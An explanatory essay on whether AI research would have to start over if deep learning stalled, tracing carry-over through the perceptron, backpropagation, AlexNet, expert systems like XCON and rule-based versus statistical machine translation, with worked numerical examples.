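# Whether AI research would have to start over if progress stopped, and how far progress in deep learning builds on itself

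## What it would mean for AI research to start over

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has changed its main method more than once. In the 1960s, many researchers wrote rules for computers to follow. The leading systems of the 2020s instead learn from examples, using a family of methods called deep learning. The best known are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models have improved quickly, but researchers disagree about whether they can keep improving until they match the whole range of human thought, a goal usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers also disagree about what would happen to the field if the models could not.

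Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of system, considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, has said that OpenAI set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years (an earlier remark quoted again in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that progress could hit a wall but probably will not (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*).

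Some people think AI research would have to start over if language models stopped improving. Others answer that ideas, data, chips, software and skills accumulate, and would be useful for whatever came next. Knowing what the field has built up helps in judging between these views.

### How the current method works

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Numbers representing a picture or a sentence pass through layers of simple units and come out as an answer. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and what the network learns is stored in these weights. They start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a program measures the error in each answer by comparing it with the right one. It then uses backpropagation, a procedure from calculus, to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts every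 weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

The step can be shown with a network that multiplies its input by a single weight, here 0.5. For an input of 2 it gives 1, and if the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a larger weight would reduce the error. Subtracting a tenth of that slope from the weight raises it to 1.3. The answer becomes 2.6, and the error falls to 0.16. Large models adjust billions of weights this way at once.

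Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of one in four, the loss on that word is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. At one in two, it would be 0.69. After pretraining, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Most leading models use the same network design, the transformer, whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most to one another.

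Progress in AI depends on several inputs, and a new method could reuse some more easily than others. Methods are ideas such as backpropagation or the transformer. Data is the text, images and recordings that a system learns from, which people have to collect, clean and often label. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10^26 FLOP.

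Software and skills are easier to overlook. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, an account of a research group of about 50 people at Microsoft, Langford (2026) writes that building a good pipeline for training models takes substantial effort. He knew of at least four separate attempts to build one, three of them in code that the rest of Microsoft Research could not see. People therefore redo work that colleagues have already done, even inside one company.

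Developers can also use finished models to train new ones. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. However, they started from existing models, and distillation alone cannot make a student better than its teacher.

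### Three ways to lose progress

When people worry about AI progress being lost, they may have any of three events in mind.

The mildest case is a stall, when the measured gains of a method stop or slow sharply. Reports of slowing progress in late 2024 were about a possible stall. Nobody loses anything already made. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, gives two likely causes. Investors may pull back because profits fail to appear, or the current approach may turn out not to suit important tasks, forcing the industry to switch and produce less for a while. He expects either kind of plateau to be temporary. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper, and energy supply and the pool of trained people keep growing. These unused resources form an overhang, which allows fast gains once a new method arrives. In Leicht's example, if language models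 had appeared when compute was 100 times more cost-efficient, developers would have scaled them up far faster. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the next method can use the same resources.

A method is a dead end if it cannot reach a stated goal however far anyone develops it, so the term has no definite meaning until someone names the goal. In *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, O'Brien (2026) interviewed Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt that he was hitting a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models. He thought that fundamental research on them had run out. "Now it's just applications," he said. Applications can still be useful for decades.

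In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) uses steam power to make a similar point. Steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, and later drove factories, trains and ships. They were unsuitable for aeroplanes and rockets, but steam turbines still generate electricity from coal, gas and nuclear fission. Brooks thinks neural networks may reach their limits in the same way, and says nobody knows when.

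The third event is a physical one, in which the models, the chips or the know-how disappear. Models are the safest of the three, at least where developers have published the weights, because a trained model is a file and anyone can copy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a danger, since nobody can recall a released model that turns out to be harmful, but copying also makes the model very hard to lose. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but developers would be repeating known steps rather than rediscovering them. Know-how looks more fragile because companies disclose little about how they develop their most advanced models, so only a small number of teams have much of it. LeCun and Chollet object to the method and are not predicting a loss of this sort.

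### A dead end can leave a lot behind

Starting over means having to redo most of the earlier work because little of it serves the new method. The work that does serve the new method is carry-over, which can include ideas, data, chips, software, tests and skills. Even if language models are a dead end for AGI, AI research would not necessarily have to start over, though people often assume it would. The limits of one method don't by themselves determine how much carry-over there would be to another.

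Fighter aircraft of the 1940s show why. A piston engine turning a propeller is a dead end for flight near the speed of sound, because propellers lose efficiency badly as their tips approach that speed. In April 1945 the Soviet government ordered the Yakovlev design bureau to develop a jet fighter. To save time, the engineers took their propeller fighter, the Yak-3, and replaced its piston engine with a German jet engine mounted under the forward fuselage. They bent the front wing spar to clear the engine and otherwise left the wings almost unchanged. The prototype flew in April 1946. A factory in Tbilisi that was still building Yak-3s switched to the new aircraft, the Yak-15, and the Soviet Union had built 280 by the end of 1947.

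When the Yak-3 was converted into the Yak-15 jet, its piston engine was replaced, but the factory, most of the airframe and the pilots' training carried over. Some of what carried over caused problems. In early ground tests the exhaust melted the skin of the rear fuselage and the tailwheel tyre, and the Yak-3's thick wing limited the jet's top speed. The air force used the Yak-15 mainly to teach piston-engine pilots to fly jets, which it did well because they found it so easy to handle. The only other piston-to-jet conversion to reach production was the Swedish Saab 21R. A new method can therefore reuse some parts of earlier work and not others, and the parts it reuses can limit how well it works.

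A field may also have to redo most of its work because it switched to a better method, even if the old one would eventually have reached the goal.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The best-known argument against counting early success as progress comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) reviewed four areas of AI for the RAND Corporation: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. The first three followed a similar pattern of early success on simple tasks and then diminishing returns. Pattern recognition had no easy successes even at the start. In chess, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could see was that programs could play on a full board, though poorly.

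The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) later credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with calling this way of thinking the first-step fallacy, and his own brother, who worked at RAND, with the quip about a monkey in a tree.

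The objection holds against anyone who treats a rising score as proof that a method will reach its goal. A climber gets higher with every branch, but the height gained doesn't show that the tree has a top. The comparison also doesn't show that any particular method has such a limit. Dreyfus needed a separate argument for that. He argued that people rely on abilities no digital program could reproduce, such as noticing things at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician Seymour Papert accused him of taking his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as evidence that none could.

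Papert's side was closer to right about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely through the brute-force search through moves that Dreyfus had thought inadequate, run on a much faster machine. Researchers did not have to start over with a fundamentally different approach to reach that goal.

Dreyfus thought some of the existing work would carry over, although the picture of the tree suggests otherwise, since a climber brings nothing useful to a launch pad. He asked whether all the work and money had been wasted and answered "Not at all", provided that researchers learned from their difficulties. The failures had tested the assumption that all thinking breaks down into separate, definite steps, and he took them as strong evidence against it. He also thought people could work together with the existing programs. A chess player, for example, could decide where on the board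 to look and leave the machine to count out the moves. But he did not expect the computer itself to carry over, and wrote that progress in the hardest areas would have to await computers "of an entirely different sort".

That prediction has fared badly. In May 2024, *Alchemy and AI*, a set of university teaching slides (Wollowski, 2024), rated neural networks as better than humans in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI then reached gold-medal scores in problem solving at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). All of these systems run on digital chips. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who hoped for a machine in which single components would not "carry out simple, easily described functions". A neural network fits that description fairly well, and it can be programmed on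 an ordinary digital computer. Researchers had to give up hand-written rules in translation and pattern recognition, much as Dreyfus thought they would, but they kept using digital computers.

### Four questions for nine episodes

One philosopher's forecast is too little evidence for a general answer. The history of AI includes at least nine episodes in which researchers abandoned a method, replaced it, rebuilt an old result with newer tools, or saw gains stall. Four questions apply to each episode: what researchers gave up, what they reused, how long the new method took to overtake the old one, and which input had been missing until then.

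The view that AI research would have to start over would gain support from episodes in which researchers discarded most of their data, software and skills along with the old method, then took about as long to catch up as that method had taken to develop. In these episodes, the missing input would typically be an idea with few links to earlier work. The opposing view would gain support from episodes in which researchers changed one component, kept the rest and surpassed the old results within a few years. This support would be strongest where the missing input was compute or data, because the idea already existed.

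How long a new method takes to overtake an old one depends heavily on when we start counting. Brooks argues that new technologies take decades of sustained effort to become practical, and points out that steam engines had been pumping mines for 57 years before the separate condenser greatly improved them. A method that seems to win in two years may have spent thirty in the laboratory. A quick win is also weak evidence about how much earlier work carried over, since the new method may just be much better.

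Chips raise a different difficulty because, as Leicht observes, the trend towards cheaper compute spans many industries and may depend little on the ups and downs of AI. An episode in which only the chips carried over would be evidence against a return to the very beginning, but weak evidence that AI research builds on itself. The most informative evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or revert one component of a system and measure how much performance they lose. Such experiments exist for some of the nine episodes.

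## Neural networks from the perceptron to AlexNet, 1958 to 2012

The early history of neural networks is the longest of the nine episodes. Researchers first showed a learning network to the public in 1958, and most had given up on the approach by the late 1960s. Interest returned in the 1980s, faded in the 1990s and came back after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Some of AlexNet's main components were more than twenty years old by then, and people disagree about why the result took so long.

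### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, called his network the perceptron. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored the work, and the first public demonstration took place in Washington on 7 July 1958, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a "retina" of sensory points with random connections to a layer of association units. An association unit fired if its inputs added up to at least a fixed threshold, and the units that fired activated a response. The hardware version, the Mark 1, had 400 input points, 512 association units and 8 outputs, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with many of the people involved.

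Only the last stage learned. In the simplest 1958 version, an association unit grew stronger whenever it was active. Rosenblatt later used an error-correction rule, which changes the weights only after a wrong answer:

new weight = old weight + rate × (right answer − given answer) × input

Suppose an output unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when their weighted sum exceeds 1.5. It should compute AND, firing only when both inputs are 1. With both weights at 0.5, the inputs (1, 1) give a sum of 1, so the unit wrongly stays off. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rule adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) × 1 to each weight, which makes both weights 1. The sum is now 2, so the unit fires. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 1, so the unit correctly stays off.

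Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights lets a perceptron solve a task, the perceptron's learning procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections, but for some tasks no such weights exist.

### XOR and the missing training rule

The simplest of these tasks is exclusive-or (XOR), where the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A unit with weights a and b and threshold t has to fire for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a and b must each be greater than t. It must stay off for (0, 0), so t cannot be negative. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires for (1, 1), where it should stay off.

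An extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The output unit keeps its two direct connections from the inputs, each with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. It fires for (1, 0), where its sum is 1, but not for (1, 1), where its sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Researchers knew this by 1961. In a review that year, quoted by Olazaran, J. K. Hawkins used XOR as the example. He noted that layered networks could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. The error-correction rule needs a right answer for every unit it corrects, but the training examples supply right answers only for the output.

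The main theorems in *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) are about tasks that involve a whole retina, the grid of points a perceptron takes as input, though people often remember the book for the XOR problem. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can tell whether the number of black squares is odd or even, a task called parity, only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina. For telling whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points that a unit must be connected to grows with the retina and reaches many hundreds on a 100 by 100 grid. These requirements defeat the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small local observations. Minsky and Papert also judged by intuition, without a proof, that work on networks with more layers would be "sterile".

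In an online comment posted under his name decades later, Minsky pointed out that backpropagation refuted none of the theorems. They concern whether suitable weights exist, and backpropagation is a way of finding them. He also wrote that networks with more layers can recognise more patterns only "at an exponentially high price in complexity", which is wrong at least for parity. A chain of 399 copies of the small XOR network above can compute the parity of 400 points, and each copy takes only two inputs.

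The book could not have caused the first decline by itself, because two of the three main American groups had left the field about three years before it came out. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had spent years on networks with several trainable layers. Widrow told Olazaran that he could not imagine a way to train them, and that he switched to other work for lack of success. A team at the Stanford Research Institute dropped its network in about 1966, as its money ran out. Its members learned the programming language LISP and built a mobile robot, Shakey, using the symbolic methods that then dominated AI. Rosenblatt continued his work until he died in 1971.

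In 1959 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised a learning rule for single-layer networks, which reduces the average squared error step by step. The rule stayed in use in telecommunications for the next twenty years. Widrow's group used it in adaptive antennas that filter out interference, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to make modems send data faster. When neural networks came back in the 1980s, researchers derived their new training method as a generalisation of this rule.

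### Backpropagation

To train a hidden unit, a program has to work out how much that unit contributed to the error at the output. In 1962 Rosenblatt proposed sending errors back towards the retina, and used the term "back-propagating", but he had no theory of how well it would work. One obstacle was that a unit's output jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The slope is zero on either side of the jump, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect, and the slope doesn't show which way to move the weight. Later researchers replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, h = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Its slope is h(1 − h).

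Consider a network with one input, one hidden sigmoid unit and one output. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0, and the weight from there to the output is 2. The hidden unit's value is 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 1. The backward calculation then runs as follows:

1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2.
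2. For the output weight, multiply by the hidden unit's value: −2 × 0.5 = −1.
3. For the hidden unit's value, multiply by the output weight instead: −2 × 2 = −4.
4. For the hidden weight, multiply that by the slope of the sigmoid and by the input: −4 × 0.25 × 1 = −1.

Subtracting a tenth of each slope changes the weights to 2.1 and 0.1. The output rises to about 1.10 and the squared error falls to about 0.81, without anyone having to specify a correct value for the hidden unit.

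The procedure also takes little computation. One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every weight and takes about as much calculation as one forward pass. Testing each weight separately would take at least one forward pass per weight, or 60 million passes for a network the size of AlexNet.

Several people found backpropagation independently. Control theorists knew a close relative of it in the 1950s, according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives by program, treats backpropagation as essentially a case of the technique called reverse mode.

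In 1970 or 1971, Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, went to see Minsky and explained that units with smooth outputs would get round the limits described in *Perceptrons*. Werbos told Olazaran that Minsky was not interested. Minsky, who remembered the visit, told Olazaran that he had considered the idea impractical because the method learned slowly, typically needing 100,000 repetitions, and could get stuck at solutions that were only locally the best. Werbos's thesis committee later accepted that the method would work but did not think it was enough for a doctorate, so he applied it to political forecasting.

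The method caught on after *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that hidden units trained this way develop useful features of their own. David Parker and Yann LeCun had arrived at similar methods at about the same time. The 1986 paper listed four references, none to Linnainmaa or Werbos, and Rumelhart said he had not heard of Werbos until well after it came out. In a limited sense, these researchers did have to start over, because the idea had existed for about fifteen years but few people knew of it.

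### The years of support vector machines

Neural networks were popular for a few years after 1986, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten digits. Neural network research then "died again", as Bottou (2017) put it in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, and reappeared two decades later under the name deep learning.

In the meantime many researchers preferred support vector machines, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Like a perceptron's output unit, a support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary. The perceptron rule stops at any boundary that classifies every training example correctly, while training a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the nearest examples on either side. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, scaled so that w·x + b equals +1 and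 −1 at those examples, the gap is 2/‖w‖ wide. Training therefore means finding the smallest weights that still separate the examples, with some allowance for errors. This problem has no local minima worse than the best solution, whereas backpropagation reduces the error step by step from random starting weights and may stop at a poor solution.

Support vector machines can also handle XOR. They use a kernel, a function that compares examples as if each had extra features. If one of those features is the product of the two inputs, a weight of −2 on it does what the hidden unit did above. But a person chooses the kernel in advance. In this respect the field had returned to the perceptron's structure, in which the first stage is fixed and only the last stage learns.

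Computer-vision researchers designed much of that first stage by hand. A common feature, SIFT, records the directions of edges in small patches of a picture. Designing features by hand was sensible when labelled collections held only tens of thousands of pictures, probably too few for a large network to learn good features from scratch.

### What AlexNet was made of

In the ImageNet contest, programs had to choose the right category for each photograph from 1,000 options and could make five guesses. The top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported a top-5 error of 15.3% for their entry, against 26.2% for the runner-up, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).

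The winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. A single network trained only on the contest's 1.2 million pictures had an error of 18.2%, eight percentage points lower than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

The network had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Training took about 90 passes through the pictures, which lasted five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, video-game graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

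| Component | When researchers introduced it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1980s | Far fewer weights to learn |
| Backpropagation | 1970s, popular from 1986 | The slope for every weight |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Enough labelled pictures for a large network |
| Rectified units | 2010, in this type of training | Faster learning |
| Fast training of image networks on graphics chips (GPUs) | By 2011 | Training in days |
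| Dropout | 2012 | Less memorising of the training pictures |

Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in a picture. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. Giving every unit in that layer its own weight for every input value would have required roughly 40 billion weights.

A rectified unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the worked example above, the sigmoid multiplied the backward signal by 0.25, the most a sigmoid can pass on. Seven hidden layers of sigmoids would multiply it by at most 1/16,384, unless large weights offset the shrinkage. A rectified unit with a positive output passes the signal back unchanged. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that rectified units reached a given training error six times faster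 than the older tanh units, whose curve also flattens at both ends. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

Dropout switches off each hidden unit in certain layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so no unit can depend on particular others being present. It roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. Without it, the network overfitted substantially, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training pictures that did not apply to new ones.

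Krizhevsky and colleagues also found that removing any one of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy (where only the first guess counts) by about two percentage points, although each held no more than 1% of the weights. A step that rescaled neighbouring units reduced top-5 error by 1.2 points, and overlapping the regions over which the network summarised its outputs reduced it by 0.3. These gains are small next to the lead over the runner-up. The effects of the biggest ingredients are harder to separate, because the network would not have trained in a reasonable time without fast chips and rectified units, or worked nearly as well without dropout. A network trained first on all 15 million pictures and then on the contest set had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one trained only on the contest set, but it also had an extra layer.

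### What researchers discarded

Hand-designed image features were the main thing AlexNet replaced. The network took in the raw colour values of the pixels, with only the average subtracted, and learned its own filters. Many filters in the first layer detected edges at particular angles, much as the hand-designed features did. Earlier researchers had therefore been right about what to look for, but their software for finding it was no longer much use for this task. Within about two years, convolutional networks dominated the contest.

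Computer-vision researchers did not have to start over completely, since their pictures, labels, contest and error measures all remained in use. They had built ImageNet by having people label pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service, and in the 2010 and 2011 contests it was used mainly to compare hand-designed features. The labeled pictures were the most expensive product of that earlier approach, and they were what neural networks needed most.

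The field also dropped a method that had revived interest in deep networks only six years earlier. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had shown how to prepare a deep network by training one layer at a time on unlabelled data, a step known as pretraining. Each layer learned to model the output of the layer below, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network from this better starting point. Krizhevsky and colleagues, working in Hinton's own group, left pretraining out of AlexNet to simplify their experiments, although they expected that it would help. Most researchers soon found that they did not need it if they had enough labelled pictures, rectified units and better starting weights. The word is still used for language models, but there it refers to training all the layers together on text.

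A method can be useful without becoming part of what replaces it. Later image networks needed little of the software written for layer-by-layer training, but the method brought researchers back to neural networks.

### Why it took so long

Olazaran's explanation is largely social. He holds that scientific controversies end when one side gathers more allies and resources, and that the winners' technical superiority is a result of winning. He argues that Minsky and Papert's results did not compel anyone to abandon networks with several layers, and that researchers concluded they should because symbolic AI had the money, the computers and the institutions.

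There is good evidence that money mattered. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office could give a project perhaps $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never won funding on that larger scale. A colleague at Cornell said that Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow" and blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that required the research it funded to have direct military relevance. But Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's early work, thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

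The interviews also give a simpler reason for the first decline than the one Olazaran prefers: researchers didn't know how to train networks with more layers. Widrow and the researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had built working machines, and they tried for years to train more layers without success. They believed in the approach, so a lack of belief doesn't explain their failure. Up to about 1970, the main thing missing was the idea of replacing step functions with sigmoids, which seems small in hindsight. Terrence Sejnowski, who built an early application of backpropagation, said the two functions look very similar but that mathematically "it's like night to day".

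The social explanation is strongest for the years between 1970 and 1986. Linnainmaa and Werbos had the method, and computers could already have run a convincing demonstration. Papert later wrote that the experiments of 1986 "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant this as a criticism, since he thought they were toy problems, but it is also evidence that progress could have come sooner. Werbos met with indifference from Minsky and from his own committee. In the early 1980s he proposed applying the method to neural networks but failed to get support. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert criticizes the standard history as a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale, in which he is given a part.

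An earlier demonstration would not have produced an earlier AlexNet, though, because useful networks needed far more calculation than toy ones. A commenter in the online discussion *the perceptron controversy* argues that neural networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon twenty years earlier, since early computers kept costs down by reusing one small processing circuit for everything. Sejnowski calculated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen about tenfold every five years for 35 years. If that rate continued, the same money bought about 160,000 times as much calculation in 2012 as in 1986, and AlexNet's six days of training would have taken more than 2,000 years on 1986 equipment of the same price.

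Data was missing as well. The contest's 1.2 million labelled pictures could be collected only once the web held huge numbers of photographs and people could be paid online to sort them. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that memory and training time were the main limits on the size of their network, and that all their experiments suggested better results would come from "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". After 1986, compute and data were probably the main obstacles. Lack of belief in neural networks may also have delayed progress by a few years, because a larger community might have found rectified units and dropout sooner and had them ready when the chips arrived.

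Different things were therefore missing at different times. The 41 years between Werbos's first version of backpropagation and AlexNet do not measure how long it takes to develop an idea, because for much of that time almost nobody was working on it. AlexNet came about three years after ImageNet existed and cheap graphics chips could train large networks.

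## Expert systems and machine translation, where methods were abandoned

After AlexNet, computer-vision researchers gave up their hand-designed features but kept using the same images and contest. The builders of expert systems, programs that use written rules to make the decisions a specialist would make, lost far more. These programs were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s, but by the mid-1990s most AI researchers had moved to other methods. Machine translation is a useful comparison because its researchers have replaced their main method several times while working on the same task.

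### How XCON worked

The best-known commercial expert system configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX-11/780 as a collection of parts, and customers' orders often left out something the machine needed. DEC first tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program that DEC came to call XCON.

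An expert system has two main parts. The rule base holds the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them. XCON's engine compared the rules' conditions with the facts in its working memory, picked one rule that matched, carried out that rule's action, and repeated the cycle with the changed facts.

Under one of McDermott's rules, slightly shortened, if the current task is assigning devices, a dual-port disk drive is unassigned, and two controllers of the right type have no devices yet, then the engine assigns the drive to both controllers. The drive then no longer counts as unassigned, so the rule stops matching for that drive and the engine moves on.

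In June 1980 XCON had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration, and descriptions of 420 components. A typical order contained 90 components, and the engine applied rules about 1,056 times to configure it, using two and a half minutes of processor time. In a formal test in late 1979, six experts spent one to two hours checking each of 50 configurations and found 12 errors in the program's knowledge. After these were corrected, XCON configured all the orders correctly. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and Middlesex University puts the savings at $25 million a year.

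XCON was therefore no dead end for the goal of configuring DEC's computers. The trouble was the cost of keeping it up to date.

### Why the rules became expensive

When an expert found a mistake, McDermott looked for the rule responsible, asked the expert what was wrong with its conditions, and changed the rule or split it in two. This works well for a few hundred rules. But the engine applies any rule whose conditions match, so a new rule can take effect in situations its author never thought of, or change a fact that another rule depends on. The number of pairs that might interfere with each other grows from about 298,000 with 772 rules to 19 million with 6,200. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer can't easily tell which ones do.

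Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it.

The 80,000 orders didn't reduce this labour because XCON, like other expert systems, had no way to learn from data. People had to find each mistake and write each correction.

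### Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

Many expert systems ran slowly on the computers of the time, so companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. built computers designed to run LISP, the main language of AI research. From about 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run LISP just as well, and the market for LISP machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

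Japan's Fifth Generation project made a similar bet with public money. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year effort to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the machine searches for a proof. The ministry spent around 54 billion yen (about $400 million). The researchers built fast machines, but few companies wanted them because ordinary processors were improving quickly and most customers' software was not written as logic.

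Cyc was an attempt to fix a weakness in the rules of expert systems, which covered only narrow subjects. XCON's rules, for example, covered only computer parts such as disk drives. Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems would stay brittle until they had common sense, and in 1984 his team began writing it down in statements such as "a person can't be in two places at once." Over four decades they entered some 30 million assertions, which took about 2,000 person-years. Developers of language models have made little use of these assertions. Their models learn much of the same knowledge from ordinary text, though less reliably.

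Some of the technology outlasted the boom as business software. Banks and insurers still run rule engines, many of them based on Rete, a fast method for matching rules to facts that Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon while XCON was being built. But AI researchers kept very little. They dropped the rule bases, the special machines and the craft of interviewing experts, none of which helped much in training neural networks later.

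By the definition used here, the abandonment of expert systems came closer to starting over than anything in the history of neural networks. Much of the work on rules was lost, but the field could move to methods that statisticians, speech-recognition engineers and the remaining neural-network researchers had been developing since the 1950s.

### Translation by rules

Early machine translation also relied on hand-written knowledge. To translate the French "la maison bleue", a rule-based program looks up each word in a dictionary to get "the", "house" and "blue", identifies the noun and the adjective, and applies a rule that puts English adjectives before nouns. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. Many people expected practical systems within a few years.

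In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, reported that human translators were faster, cheaper and more accurate than machines. It saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future and recommended basic research in linguistics and better tools for translators. American funding for machine translation nearly stopped for more than a decade.

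The ALPAC report ended funding for machine translation, but the rule-based method survived and had most of its commercial success afterward. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown programs, founded Systran two years after the report. The US Air Force adopted Systran's rule-based system in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976.

### Translation as a noisy channel

In the late 1980s a group at IBM tried translating with hardly any grammar at all. Its members came from speech recognition, where engineers treated sound as a garbled version of a sentence and looked for the most likely original. They treated French in the same way, as English that had passed through a noisy channel. For a French sentence f, the program chooses the English sentence e that maximises

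P(e) × P(f given e)

The first factor, from a language model, is the probability that someone would write e in English. The second, from a translation model, is the probability that e would come out as f in French. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which also divides by P(f), but that number is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice. With invented probabilities, the candidates for "la maison bleue" might compare like this:

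| Candidate | P(e), per million | P(f given e) | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| the house blue | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the blue house | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| the white house | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

"The house blue" matches the French word for word but is poor English, while "the white house" is common English but a poor match for the French. The system chooses "the blue house" because it is both good English and a good match, although nobody has written a rule about adjectives.

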